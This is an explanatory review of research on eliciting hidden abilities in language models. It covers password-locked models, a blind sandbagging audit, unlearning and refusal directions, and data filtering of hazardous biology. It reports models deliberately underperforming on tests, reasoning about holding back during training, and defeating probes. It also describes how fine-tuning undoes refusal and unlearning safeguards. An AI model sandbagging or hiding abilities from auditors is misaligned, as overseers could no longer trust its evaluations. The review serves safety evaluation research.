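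The unrelated reasoning examples are the better test of whether cheating returns, because they contained no cheating. After training on them, this model's rate of cheating roughly doubled, whichever way He and colleagues had corrected it, but stayed well below the original model's 26.1%. So harmless training weakened the corrections a little but did not undo them.

On Qwen3-4B, a smaller model, PEARL was less durable than ordinary fine-tuning after training on 2,000 cheating examples. After the unrelated training, all three corrected models cheated between 4% and 5.2% of the time.

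In the other experiment, fine-tuning GPT-OSS-20B on insecure computer code led it to give harmful replies to unrelated questions 29.5% of the time. Fine-tuning on general safety examples reduced the rate to 3.83%. Another 18,000 examples of insecure code raised it to 14.82%, while the rate for the model corrected with PEARL stayed below 2%. Training on unrelated reasoning changed the rate very little.

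Any model that can read the hint can follow it, so a low cheating rate does not mean that the model cannot cheat. These results therefore measure how firmly a tendency is set. Refusal is also a tendency, and a customer might unintentionally weaken it by fine-tuning a model on harmless data.

### When nothing comes back

All these experiments used little training. Deeb and Roger trained on 628 questions, Yoon and colleagues ran at most 47 steps, and the sealing study used about 2,000 examples on WMDP. If the ability doesn't return in one of these tests, that recipe and amount of training were not enough to restore it. Someone who has downloaded the weights can train for much longer and try many recipes.

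Deeb and Roger tested RepNoise, a method that scrambles a model's internal representations of harmful material to make them hard to restore by fine-tuning. They searched through more training settings for RepNoise than for the other methods, and eventually got the same accuracy from the protected model as from fine-tuning the original. A tester who tried only a few settings might have reported that the knowledge was gone.

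If testers train the model on too much virology text, it will learn virology from the training itself. Testers who use independent facts can train on many of them without teaching the model the ones in the test. But if an unlearning method hid each fact in a different part of the model, training on four groups of facts would leave the fifth hidden, however long the training went on. Deeb and Roger acknowledge that their test could miss knowledge hidden in this way, and that it therefore cannot guarantee that the knowledge is gone.

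Their design does not work for skills. Sondej and colleagues tried to make models forget how to write Python, and programming can't be divided into independent pieces. A model trained on half of a collection of Python functions will get better at the other half even if it has never seen Python before. For skills like this, a tester has to instead compare how much training the model needs to recover the skill with how much a reference model that was never trained on it needs to learn it.

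## Experiments in which the hidden ability was planted

When testers train a real model further and no ability appears, they can't tell whether the model lacked it or the training was too weak to bring it out. Researchers can avoid this problem by hiding an ability themselves. They take a model that does a task well, train it to do the task badly except under a condition that only they know, and then try to recover the ability without using that condition. Suppose the model scores 70% under the secret condition and 10% otherwise. A recovery method that reaches 65% has recovered 55 of the 60 hidden percentage points. One that reaches only 15% has failed, because the model is known to have the ability.

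Such experiments can therefore check one premise of the inability argument, that fine-tuning reliably brings out whatever ability a model has.

### Locking an ability behind a password

Greenblatt and colleagues built each password-locked model by training it to imitate a strong model's answers when the prompt contained the password and a weaker model's answers when it did not. For programming, the strong model had seven billion parameters and the weaker one had one billion. Without the password, the locked model attempts the problems and does poorly, with no sign of refusing.

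The experiments used five tasks: writing programs, solving mathematics problems, answering MMLU questions, explaining the mistake in a faulty program, and a toy task of applying a chain of simple functions to four digits. The first four tasks used separate sets of problems for creating the lock, trying to undo it, and scoring the result, so a model could not raise its score by memorizing answers.

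They then fine-tuned the locked models on good answers, without the password. On tasks with long answers, a single demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance, and 512 demonstrations were not much better than four. A single demonstration, like the ten examples that Łucki and colleagues used, was too little training to have taught the skill.

Recovering the hidden ability on MMLU took a few hundred demonstrations. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that a multiple-choice answer gives the model less to learn from than a whole program does, and is easier to memorize. WMDP is also multiple-choice, so if testers fine-tune a model on a dozen virology answers in that format and its score does not change, they have learned very little about whether it knows virology.

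Testers often have good demonstrations for only part of what they want to measure, so the researchers also trained on one area and tested on others. A model locked on both programming and mathematics recovered both abilities after training on demonstrations of only one. This worked even when each area had its own password, although those locks were of poorer quality. On MMLU, the amount of transfer varied by subject. The researchers suggest that transfer may occur because giving correct answers in general is a more prominent behaviour for the model than giving correct answers in biology. Deeb and Roger's test on unlearned facts relies on a similar effect.

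On the programming critique task, fine-tuning the locked model on reference critiques never brought it up to the ceiling, the score it got with the password, however many critiques the researchers used. The strong model for this task had gone through reinforcement learning and was better than a model trained only on the reference critiques. When the researchers fine-tuned the locked model on the strong model's critiques, it came very close to the ceiling. The reference critiques had therefore limited how much of the ability was recovered, and a tester without the password could not have known that the model was capable of more.

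### When nobody can demonstrate the skill

The critiques are a small example of a problem that grows as models improve. If a model could design experiments better than any virologist, no virologist could write demonstrations at its level. Greenblatt and colleagues simulated this situation by fine-tuning locked models on answers from a weaker model, Llama 7B. The locked models ended up better than Llama 7B but often far below what they could do with the password. More demonstrations of the same quality did not close the gap.

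Greenblatt and colleagues point out that Anthropic had tested Claude 3's weapons-related and cyber abilities by fine-tuning it on demonstrations from an earlier version of Claude. Their result weakens the evidence that Claude 3 lacked any ability this training failed to reveal.

Testers may be able to recognize a skill that nobody can demonstrate. For example, a person who can't write a program can run one and see whether it works. In one of the reward-based methods that Greenblatt and colleagues tried, the model attempted 640 problems, a checker marked the attempts, and the model trained on the best 64. They repeated this 50 times without giving the model the password.

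This recovered most of the hidden ability in programming and critiques, but only when the locked model's ordinary answers were good enough to start from. A round of 640 attempts gives a locked model 64 correct answers to learn from if it is right 10% of the time, but usually one or none if it is right once in a thousand attempts. In mathematics, the locked model imitated a weak one-billion-parameter model that was very bad at the subject, so it rarely found good solutions and training recovered less. Starting with a few mediocre demonstrations and then rewarding good attempts often worked better than rewards alone.

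Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration Hacking*, trained models to underperform deliberately on biosecurity and AI research tasks. Reward-based training failed to restore the models' ability, but training on ordinary worked examples quickly restored it. This supports Clymer and colleagues' view that a failure to learn from rewards is weak evidence of inability. However, testers would most need reward-based training for skills that exceed their own.

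### Sandbagging and its causes

An AI model sandbags when it performs below its ability on a test, either deliberately or because it was designed to. Poor testing can also produce a low score, and the score alone isn't enough to tell these causes apart.

Developers might arrange for a model to underperform in front of an auditor. Greenblatt and colleagues compare this to Volkswagen hiding its cars' high emissions. A password-locked model directly imitates this case, since its trainers can bring out the ability and the auditor can't.

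A model might also choose to underperform, for example to avoid further safeguards or a decision not to release it. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) includes this case when it defines sandbagging as deliberately suppressing or concealing abilities in response to tests of dangerous behaviour. Jang and colleagues found that leading models sometimes reason explicitly about holding back during training if they have enough information about their situation. The models did so more often when they picked up the information from their surroundings than when the prompt supplied it, but they mostly lacked a tendency to act on such plans. This is evidence that a model could choose to sandbag, but it does not show that any released model has hidden a dangerous ability this way.

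When a model underperforms, often nobody intended it and the testers have failed to elicit what the model can do. Greenblatt and colleagues mention a finding that some models gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated. Training can also cause underperformance by accident. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* that this might result from shallow unlearning, or from training that stops open refusals without addressing quieter ones.

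*Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* describes a test that adds random noise to a model's weights. Noise usually makes a model worse, but it can improve a sandbagging model by disrupting whatever holds its performance down. In one setting, the noise brought out the full performance of Mistral Large, a released model that was underperforming without being told to. By itself, the improvement doesn't show whether the model was holding back or the original prompt had failed to bring out its best.

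Testers who want to estimate what someone could do with a model need to bring out its hidden abilities, regardless of why they are hidden. The reason matters more for deciding what else to distrust. For example, a developer that rigged one test may have rigged others.

### A blind audit of five models

Taylor and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute, the research organization FAR.AI and Anthropic, tested whether investigators could detect sandbagging. A red team of three or four people prepared five models, and a blue team of similar size tried to identify which ones were sandbagging. The institute published the results in December 2025.

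Two of the models, code-named Cedar and Oak, were password-locked versions of Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters. Without the password, they imitated a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. Cedar underperformed on many kinds of test, and Oak did so only on hacking exercises. The other three were benign. Baobab overused double negatives and Maple sometimes switched languages while reasoning, habits the red team had added to mislead the investigators. Yew was a copy of the 8-billion-parameter Llama with extra layers that did nothing except make it look larger.

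The red team had to show that each sandbagger scored at least ten points higher with the password on at least one test, and that no benign model had lost more than five points on any test in the game. The blue team had 160 person-hours to read the models' answers, try different prompts and examine their activations. It then had another 80 hours when it could also train the models. To win, it had to put at least a 90% probability on sandbagging for both sandbaggers and no more than 50% for each benign model.

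| Model | What it was | Blue team's probability of sandbagging, without training | With training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagger on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagger on hacking exercises | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Benign | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Benign | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Benign | 95% | 95% |

The blue team judged one model correctly in the first stage and two in the second. It was confident that Cedar was "the only model that should be deployed". Its one correct verdict in the first stage was on Oak, but the test on which it most suspected Oak was a reasoning test where Oak was not sandbagging. Although it had the original 8-billion-parameter Llama for comparison, it wrongly suspected Yew, a copy of that model, partly because it expected the models in the game to be more capable.

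Five models are too few to show much about how often such an audit would fail. Someone tossing a coin for each model would get one or fewer right about 19% of the time. Taylor and colleagues also acknowledge that the rules may have pushed the blue team's probabilities towards the extremes. In an easier practice game, with models the red team had made little effort to disguise, the blue team caught one of the two sandbaggers and had no false positives. One sandbagger in that game had learned from instructions to underperform and sometimes made obviously intentional mistakes, whereas Cedar's wrong answers looked like those of a weaker model.

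Prompting mostly misled the blue team. It tried sixteen system prompts and some worked examples, but some seemingly irrelevant prompts raised the scores of benign models as much as those of the sandbaggers. Training recovered the hidden performance much better. For each test, the blue team fine-tuned a model repeatedly on one correct answer written by a stronger model. This raised Cedar's score above what it reached with its password. The blue team ran out of time to train Oak on a hacking exercise, but the researchers did so after the game, and Oak improved by about 35 points.

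Training on one kind of test raised scores on another much more for Cedar than for Oak. Training Cedar on one example from a science test raised its score on hacking exercises by 17 points. Oak hid only one ability, and training it on other tests barely raised its hacking score. Greenblatt and colleagues had found that unlocking one ability often unlocked others, but they trained on areas that were also locked. Testers who don't know which abilities a model is hiding can't count on training in one area to unlock another, so they need a good demonstration of the task that worries them.

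### Why honest models improve too

The blue team hoped that a single demonstration would improve a sandbagger much more than an honest model. The sandbaggers improved a great deal, but some honest models also improved. Baobab gained ten points on the science test, which helped persuade the blue team that it was sandbagging. The 8-billion-parameter Llama, which they knew to be honest, gained ten points on a set of reasoning questions.

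An honest model can also improve after training on one good example, which may show it how to set out its working or how long to persist before answering, or may teach it something new. In the most extreme case, the models played noughts and crosses against a program that always made the same moves in the same situations. A single demonstration contained a sequence of moves that would succeed every time, and training on it raised most models' scores to nearly 100%. The models had learned to repeat a game, so their improvement was not evidence that they had been hiding any skill.

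The same problem affects estimates of how much a known sandbagger was hiding. Oak's password raised its score on the 78 hacking exercises by 13 points (about ten exercises), while training raised it by about 35 points (about 27 exercises). Most of the gain from training came from something other than undoing the lock, so a tester who treated all of it as hidden ability would have overestimated how much Oak was hiding nearly threefold.

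Testers can partly correct for this by giving an honest model the same training, just as recovery experiments need a never-trained reference. If honest models usually gain ten points on a test, a gain of ten is weak evidence of sandbagging and a gain of 35 is much stronger evidence. On noughts and crosses, even a large gain would not be suspicious. But honest models differ in how much they gain, and in the game the blue team could not use the original version of each model as a reference. A developer auditing its own model could compare it with an earlier version.

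Taylor and colleagues conclude that developers may find it easier to remove sandbagging than to detect it. They recommend training a model on the actual test tasks before measuring what it can do, which also corrects for ordinary elicitation failures. Overestimating the model's ability is less of a problem here, since anyone who can fine-tune the model could get the same improvement. Detection still matters, according to the AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* (2025), because sandbagging could be a sign of other deceptive behaviour. However, outside testers often can't train the models they examine, and for open-ended research it may be impossible to write a correct answer to train on.

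### How closely a planted lock resembles the real thing

Like refusal training, password-locking is often easy to undo with a little further training. But a locked model attempts the task and does badly instead of openly refusing. In the audit, the blue team trained the models to stop refusing harmful requests. Refusals fell to almost zero, but the sandbaggers' scores on most tests got worse. Testers who measured only what a model can do without its refusals, as Dombrowski and colleagues did for ordinary open models, would therefore have missed what Cedar and Oak were hiding. Earlier studies had recovered locked abilities with further training, though often using examples much closer to the test questions.

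Greenblatt and colleagues give reasons why their locks may be easier to undo than natural ones. They trained most of the strong models specifically to do well on the task, which may have made the good answers unusually easy to recover. A chatbot that refuses virology questions has usually had no such training in answering them. The condition that opened the lock was also very simple. They conclude that their results are less informative about accidental failures of elicitation than about deliberate sandbagging.

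They also tested the concern that fine-tuning a lock onto a finished model changes it only superficially. In the toy task, small models trained from scratch with the lock in place needed two to four times as much data to unlock as models locked afterwards. All of them eventually unlocked, and the total number of demonstrations was still small. The models had only 18 million parameters and the task was made of 32 simple functions, so the experiment supports the main results but doesn't show what would happen in a large language model that learned to hide an ability during pretraining.

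Real sandbagging might be easier to detect than the planted kind. Taylor and Bloom, two members of the project, note in *Auditing games for sandbagging paper* that a locked model does not need to reason about when to underperform. A real sandbagger probably would, and its written reasoning might give it away. But it might also adapt to resist training. The audit's success with single demonstrations may therefore overstate how well that method would work on real sandbaggers, and its poor record at detection may understate how easily they could be caught.

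*Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) covers five other kinds of planted concealment, including models prompted to answer wrongly and models that learned through rewards to underperform. Its recovery method uses activations recorded while the model answers honestly. A tester who doesn't know what makes the model answer honestly would first have to find out, which makes the method less useful in a real audit. *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026) notes that anyone with enough access to intervene on a model's internals could usually fine-tune it instead, and fine-tuning already brings out hidden abilities.

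Fine-tuning does not always fully recover a hidden ability. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) tried two kinds of fine-tuning on two password-locked Mistral models. The better kind reached average scores of 39% and 21%, with large differences between runs, while putting five solved examples in the prompt gave 58% and 51%. With a lock that was harder to remove, fine-tuning did better than the solved examples, scoring 58% and 34% against 27% and 28%.

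The solved examples probably worked as much because of how the models were locked as because of the prompts. Greenblatt and colleagues had warned that their locked models were a poor test of prompting, because they had made no special effort to make the models resist it. A recovery method that works on one planted ability may fail on another, even in the same base model. Testers who check their methods on planted abilities therefore need several kinds of lock, and should count a method as reliable only for the kinds it has opened.

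## Looking inside the model

Question-and-answer tests and further training both judge a model by its answers. Someone with access to the weights can also examine the model's activations as it processes a question. If these differ consistently between the right and wrong options of virology questions, the model has some information about which option is right, even if it refuses to answer or picks a wrong one. Unlike further training, examining activations doesn't change the weights, so it can't teach the model the subject.

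### Probes and directions

At each layer, a mid-sized language model represents every token as a list of about 4,000 numbers, called activations. A probe is a small classifier that uses these numbers to predict something about the text. To find out whether a model represents truth, for example, researchers run it on statements marked true or false, train a probe to tell the two groups apart from their activations, and test the probe on new statements.

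The simplest probes are linear. They multiply each of the 4,000 numbers by a weight, add up the results and check whether the total passes a threshold. If the activations are a point in a space with 4,000 dimensions, the weights define the direction in which the total rises fastest. In *Beyond forgetting*, Huu-Tien, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) use these probes to get directions for concepts such as truthfulness, relying on the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that models encode high-level concepts as directions.

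Cosine similarity measures how alike two directions are. It is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. In thousands of dimensions, two random directions are nearly always close to right angles. A bound in *Beyond forgetting* implies that in 4,000 dimensions, a random direction's cosine similarity to any given concept will be between -0.05 and 0.05 at least 98% of the time.

*Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) describes a successful linear probe as a lower bound on the information in a model's activations, as long as researchers compare the probe's accuracy with a baseline. They need a baseline because a probe trained on enough virology answers may itself learn some virology, or a habit such as preferring long answers. The best baseline is the same kind of probe trained on the activations of a model that was never taught the subject.

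### A wrapper around an old ability

In *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks* (2024), Jain, Kirk and colleagues studied small models whose abilities they had chosen. In the main experiment, they trained a model to count particular letters in a string, mostly a, and then fine-tuned it to count b. In some of the fine-tuning data, every string had one more b than a, so the model could get the right answer by counting the a's and adding one.

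Some of the fine-tuned models became very bad at counting a's. But a linear probe on their intermediate layers could still recover the number of a's, and deleting between 5 and 15 neurons restored most of the old performance. Jain and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning left the original ability almost untouched and added a thin "wrapper", a small local change to what the model did with the count. This was clearest when they fine-tuned with small adjustments at each step. With larger ones, the probe sometimes recovered the count less well.

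The old ability also returned quickly with further training. When at least a tenth of the original counting tasks had been about b's, the models recovered it within 100 to 1,000 steps. When almost none had been about b's, they needed about 3,000 steps, only about a third fewer than the 4,500 needed by models that had first learned to count b's and then had to learn a's.

In a second experiment, Jain and colleagues took models that write simple children's stories and fine-tuned them in several ways to stop including plot twists. They then trained the models to include twists again. For comparison, they gave this second round of training to a model whose original training contained no twists.

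| Share of stories with a twist | Before retraining | After 30 steps | After 300 steps | After 3,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six models fine-tuned to avoid twists | 12–69% | 44–88% | 50–81% | 75–94% |
| Model that had seen no twists | 12% | 31% | 44% | 81% |

Before the retraining, three of the six models still wrote twists in at least 44% of their stories, so the fine-tuning had not worked well on them. The fairest comparison is between the reference and the two models that also started at 12%. After 30 steps, those two reached 56% and 44%, while the reference reached 31%. The figures are noisy (one model went from 88% to 50% between 30 and 300 steps), but the fine-tuned models were ahead at both points. Jain and colleagues also trained probes to detect twists, using models trained with and without twists to set the highest and lowest readings they could expect. None of the gentler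 fine-tuning methods removed a meaningful amount of the information about twists.

*Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) reports something similar in small networks. Supposedly erased knowledge was still detectable in the weights, and further training, even on other data, tended to restore its original encoding. These measurements are possible because the networks are small, but large language models may behave differently.

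### How models represent refusal

According to *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, Arditi and colleagues found in 2024 that a single direction in the activations controls refusal in chatbots. Moving the activations along it makes a model refuse even harmless requests. One direction could hardly hold everything a model knows about virology, so if it largely determines whether the model refuses, refusal is mostly separate from the withheld knowledge, much like the wrapper in Jain and colleagues' small models.

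*Minionese* describes a 2025 study in which whole families of directions could control refusal. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) found that activations at one point in the prompt group requests by how harmful they are, while activations at a later point group them by whether the model refuses. The two groupings do not always match, so a model can represent a request as harmful and still answer it.

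Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, compared eleven kinds of refusal, including refusals of harmful requests, of requests with missing information and of requests beyond the model's abilities. Each kind had its own direction, and the similarity between two of them was typically 0.4 to 0.6. Random directions would have a similarity close to zero, so these have a lot in common, although Joad and colleagues stress their differences. Pushing a model along any of the eleven had nearly the same effect, raising its refusals of harmful and harmless requests together. The choice of direction changed the style of the refusal, such as whether the model cited a policy, asked for more information or deflected the question.

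To find out why, Joad and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations into many separate features. They found a core of features common to different kinds of refusal, plus others specific to a subject or style. If a model's statement that it is unable to help comes partly from the same features as a safety refusal, that statement is poor evidence that the model lacks the ability.

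### Neurons that work against an answer

Unlearning might also leave knowledge in place and add something that blocks it. If a method removes a fact, the neurons that used to push the model towards the right answer should push less hard. If it only hides the fact, they should push about as hard as before, while other neurons push the opposite way. Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Erase or Hide?*, tested this by estimating each neuron's influence on an answer:

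influence = the neuron's activation × the rate at which the answer's probability rises with that activation

If a neuron's activation is 2 and each unit of activation raises the answer's probability by 0.03, the neuron's influence is 0.06. A negative influence means the neuron makes the answer less likely.

Yang and colleagues used several methods, including gradient ascent, DPO, NPO and RMU, to make a Llama model with three billion parameters unlearn facts about celebrities. With most methods, negative influence grew much more than positive influence shrank. They call the neurons responsible "spurious unlearning neurons". These neurons appeared mainly in the parts of the model that decide which earlier tokens to draw on.

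They also used the logit lens, which treats an intermediate layer's activations as if they came from the last layer and reads off the probabilities. They compared the right answer with one random wrong answer. After one method, which combines gradient ascent with ordinary training on the retain set, the right answer had the higher probability only about 20% of the time in layers 18 to 27. A model that had lost the facts would score about 50%, so one that is wrong this consistently must still hold information about which answer is right.

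Yang and colleagues then retrained the models on a tenth of the forgotten facts and tested them on others, using only questions that the unlearned models had answered wrongly. Each question had three options, so a model that knew nothing and guessed would score about 33%. The gradient ascent model scored 68% and the RMU model 53%, which is good evidence of hidden knowledge. The DPO model scored 32% and the NPO model 18%, and both could have been guessing. After retraining on three-tenths of the facts, the DPO model reached 47%, but the NPO model stayed below 20%. However, a Qwen model of similar size recovered to 48% after NPO, so differences between methods may not carry over from one model to another.

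Yang and colleagues propose a method that penalizes any growth in negative influence during unlearning. On Llama, it kept the score after retraining below 15%. The retraining scores are better evidence for the method than the influence measurements, which are a weak test because the method trains the model to do well on them.

### Dangerous knowledge and toxic language

Developers may also want a model to unlearn abusive language. Atil, Gupta and Passonneau (2026), in *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions*, argue that this needs a different method from unlearning dangerous knowledge because models represent the two differently. They draw partly on earlier studies, which found that recalling a fact depends on fairly specific positions in the text and ranges of layers, whereas toxic language arises mostly in later layers. One of these studies also found that DPO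 made a model less toxic by teaching it to bypass the internal vectors that promote toxic text, which remained largely in place.

Atil and colleagues trained separate probes for toxic text at different layers of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The probe directions from different layers mostly had a similarity below 0.5, so no single direction described toxicity throughout the model. Training with an objective like RMU's reduced toxic output by only 2–3%. A method that targeted the probe directions at nine layers reduced it by 6–24%, depending on the model.

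For dangerous knowledge, a modified form of RMU did better than the older versions on three of four models but failed on Llama. One method may therefore not suit both purposes, and evidence about whether unlearning removed one kind of behaviour or only hid it may not apply to the other. Because the training data also differed, the contrast between the two methods does not by itself prove that the models represent the two kinds of behaviour differently.

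### Six unlearned models

Doshi and Stickland concluded that unlearning teaches a model something like a refusal filter. If so, suppressing refusals should bring the knowledge back. A 2026 replication tested this on six versions of Llama 3 (8 billion parameters), each of which had unlearned hazardous biology by a different method. Only one, made with a variant of RMU called ILU-RMU, had a refusal direction clean enough for the test. Suppressing refusals cut this model's refusal rate on harmful requests from 98% to zero, but its WMDP biology score did not improve. The result ruled out a gain of more than 1.4 points with 95% confidence, so in this model at least, unlearning and refusal were separate.

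The replication then looked for directions connected with the forgotten biology and intervened on them. Random directions and a matched control produced no significant recovery. The original Llama model scored 73.2%.

| Unlearning method | Score after unlearning | Best score after intervention | Share of lost points regained |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 26.6% | 56.4% | 64% |
| ILU-RMU | 34.3% | 57.9% | 61% |
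| RMU | 28.0% | 53.9% | 57% |
| IDK-AP | 34.9% | 42.1% | 19% |
| GradDiff | – | no confirmed recovery | – |
| NPO-ILU | – | no confirmed recovery | – |

The NPO model had the largest recovery, but this result is the hardest to interpret because the model wrote incoherent text whatever the input. The two RMU models give better evidence. Even so, when their answers changed from wrong to right, their written reasoning supported the new answer only 40% to 47% of the time. For questions they had answered correctly all along, their reasoning supported the answer 60% to 63% of the time, so some of the bad reasoning was damage from the unlearning.

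Training the six models on school mathematics gave a similar result for the RMU model, whose biology score rose from 28.1% to 69.5% while its MMLU score fell slightly. The GradDiff model's biology score also rose, from 26.4% to 54.1%, but so did its MMLU score, from 24.9% to 54.7%. Before this training it was guessing on nearly everything, so its low biology score was weak evidence about its knowledge of biology in particular. The mathematics is very unlikely to have taught it virology, but much of the gain could come from the model again favoring the longest answer. The NPO-ILU model's biology score rose to 44.3%, but the model still wrote nonsense.

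The evidence that RMU hides knowledge is strong, and it agrees with the earlier tests that trained RMU models further. For GradDiff and NPO-ILU, the replication does not show that the knowledge was hidden. It does not show that the knowledge was removed either, since a different intervention might have recovered it, and all six models came from the same original.

### When a probe finds nothing

A blank result from a probe means that this kind of probe could not read the knowledge at the layers examined, but the knowledge may still be there in a form the probe cannot use. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) proves that a model's activations can hold information that does not show in its answers, because of how the model's last step works. That step turns activations into a score for every possible token, then turns the scores into probabilities. Adding the same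 amount to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged, so scores of 2, 1 and 0 give the same probabilities (67%, 24% and 9%) as scores of 7, 6 and 5. If moving the activations in some direction raises every score equally, anything the model stores along that direction has no effect on its output.

RMU had looked good under linear probes that tried to pick the right option in a multiple-choice question. Reisizadeh and colleagues instead trained a probe at each layer to write out answers, using 80% of the forgotten questions for training and the rest for testing. These probes recovered more hazardous biology from the RMU model than from models that had scored worse on the multiple-choice test. In a separate test on news articles, they asked in what year Paul O'Grady hosted a stag party for Elton John and David Furnish. Three unlearned models gave wrong years, but for each of them a probe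 a few layers before the end produced the correct year, 2005.

Such a probe has many adjustable weights and trains on the forgotten subject, so it may learn some typical answers itself. Running it on a model that never saw the material would show how much it learns this way. The logit lens avoids this problem because it needs no training, but it reads activations through the model's own last step, which may ignore the relevant direction. *Layer-Targeted Multilingual Knowledge Erasure in Large Language Models* (2026) treats a fall to about 1.5% on the logit lens as confirmation that the model no longer holds the forgotten facts, but the model could still hold them in a form the lens doesn't detect.

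*A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (Dingeto, 2026) proposes a probe intended to distinguish models that hide an answer from models that lack it. The probe adapts a police technique that presents a suspect with the true detail of a crime among plausible alternatives and looks for a stronger reaction to the true one. It compares a model's activations on the right and wrong options of questions the model answers correctly, and takes the average difference as a direction. It then uses that direction to find the option the model recognizes in other questions.

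On a password-locked model, the probe picked the right option for 93% of the concealed answers. On another version of the same 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, RMU reduced the probe's accuracy from 85% to 39%, close to the 35% it reached on questions whose answers the model had never known. Dingeto interprets such a fall as evidence that the knowledge is gone, but counts knowledge as erased if no prompt, password or trigger brings it back, which leaves out recovery by further training. Łucki and colleagues restored most of an RMU model's lost score by training it on ten examples, so a model on which the probe does poorly may still need little training to regain the ability.

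Dingeto also trained a model to defeat the probe. The probe's readings fell to the level for unknown questions, although the model still scored 71% when given its trigger. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026), a study of small networks, found that stronger probes could still read a feature that training had suppressed in the output, but it cautions against assuming that large models work the same way. *The Geometry of Ignorance* (2026) proposes its own measure of hidden knowledge and concludes that no measure taken at a single stage reliably predicts whether someone could recover that knowledge. Even a correct blank reading from Dingeto's probe does not show whether the model lost the knowledge or never had it.

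## Models trained from the start without the material

The surest way to know that a model never had some piece of knowledge is to keep it out of the training text. If researchers also train a second model in the same way on the full text, the comparison is close to a controlled experiment, because the two models differ in little besides the missing material and chance variation. The filtered model can then serve as a never-trained baseline for measuring how hard it is to recover the knowledge after it has been suppressed or removed in another model.

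Yoon and colleagues had a reference model trained without material about ten invented authors, and Jain and colleagues had one trained without plot twists in children's stories. Doing the same for a real subject means paying for the first stage of training at least twice, and few groups have done it.

### Hazardous biology, with and without

O'Brien and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, first on 500 billion tokens of general web text and then on 50 billion tokens with a larger share of instructional and specialist material. They trained the ordinary model on all of the data. For the strongly filtered model, they used the keyword list without the classifier, which removed 8.42% of the documents in the first phase and 9.36% in the second. For the weakly filtered model, they used the same list in the first phase and added the classifier in the second,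 which removed only 4.96% of the second phase's documents. They repeated a little of the remaining text for the filtered models so that every model had the same amount of training.

The comparison is imperfect because the filtered models also missed a good deal of harmless science, and some hazardous documents probably got through. According to *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025), the filter caught 98% of the material it targeted, but that material made up only 44% of what it caught. Even so, O'Brien and colleagues found no drop in scores on the 53 MMLU subjects outside biology, or on tests of common sense and reading comprehension.

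They also made suppressed versions of the ordinary model using a method called circuit breaking. Like RMU, it disturbs the model's activations on hazardous text, but it does so by training the model until those activations point at right angles to their original direction. One variant also trains the model against adversarial tampering with its activations.

When the researchers only asked questions, the suppressed and filtered models did about equally badly on hazardous biology, so nobody could have told from the scores which models had been trained on the material. Circuit breaking looked slightly more effective on multiple-choice questions, and filtering looked slightly more effective when the model could not see the answer options.

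The difference appeared when O'Brien and colleagues trained the models further on Wikipedia text unrelated to biology. The suppressed models' biology scores rose quickly, while the filtered models' scores did not change. The models did not learn the answers from this text, so the suppressed ones must have had them already. This is probably the cleanest evidence so far that a large model with suppressed knowledge differs from one that never had it.

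### Ten thousand steps on the missing subject

A harder test is to train the models on the missing subject. O'Brien and colleagues did this with WMDP's biology forget set, the documents from which they had drawn their keyword list. They trained on the set twice, which took 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The filtered models resisted this training for the whole run. Earlier safeguards had failed within several hundred steps at most, and O'Brien and colleagues report a more than tenfold improvement over methods applied after pretraining.

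The 305 million tokens are a small amount, about 0.06% of the models' original training data, and each run took about 17 hours on two graphics processors. O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone able to run 100 steps could almost certainly run thousands more. They think good text would be harder to get than computing power, since the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make, and assembling actually hazardous material would take rarer expertise. That is plausible, but the $200,000 also paid for writing the exam questions, and the forget set includes published papers, which only had to be selected.

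The ordinary model was also no expert. The researchers stopped training it once it passed 50% on WMDP's biology questions, and on their stricter multiple-choice version it scored only about eight points higher than one of the filtered models. Further training of that filtered model therefore had only a small gap to close, at least on that test. The version with hidden answer options separates the models better, because the filtered model scored at chance on it.

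Small rises in score are also hard to interpret. When O'Brien and colleagues tampered with the filtered models' activations, the multiple-choice scores rose surprisingly far, but the scores with the options hidden did not. They suspect that the tampering brought out general tricks for choosing between options. They also added false statements about biology to the training text, hoping to make the filtered models even more resistant, but the models' scores on the real questions often rose. False statements should not teach true facts, so the models most likely learned what biology answers tend to look like.

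### When the prompt supplies the knowledge

A filtered model can still use information given in its prompt. To test this, O'Brien and colleagues had the chatbot Claude write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of biology papers. They asked for questions that a non-expert would find hard without the abstract and trivial with it. Both the filtered models and the ordinary model did well when the abstract was in the prompt.

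Under Greenblatt and colleagues' definition, this does not show that the filtered models had the ability, because the prompt contained the knowledge. The models could understand a passage and pick the matching answer, and a filter aimed at biology would not remove that skill.

O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find the right passage can also read it, so the model may not help much. That seems right for a single fact in a single abstract, but it is less reassuring for a model that can search thousands of papers and combine them, which their test did not cover. They also see a possible use in closed models, where a developer could connect the model to a database of sensitive knowledge for trusted users only.

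Circuit breaking did better than filtering here. The suppressed models resisted answering correctly even when given the answer, presumably because the method interferes with any processing of the subject, wherever the information comes from. Combining filtering and circuit breaking gave the best results across the attacks that O'Brien and colleagues tested individually.

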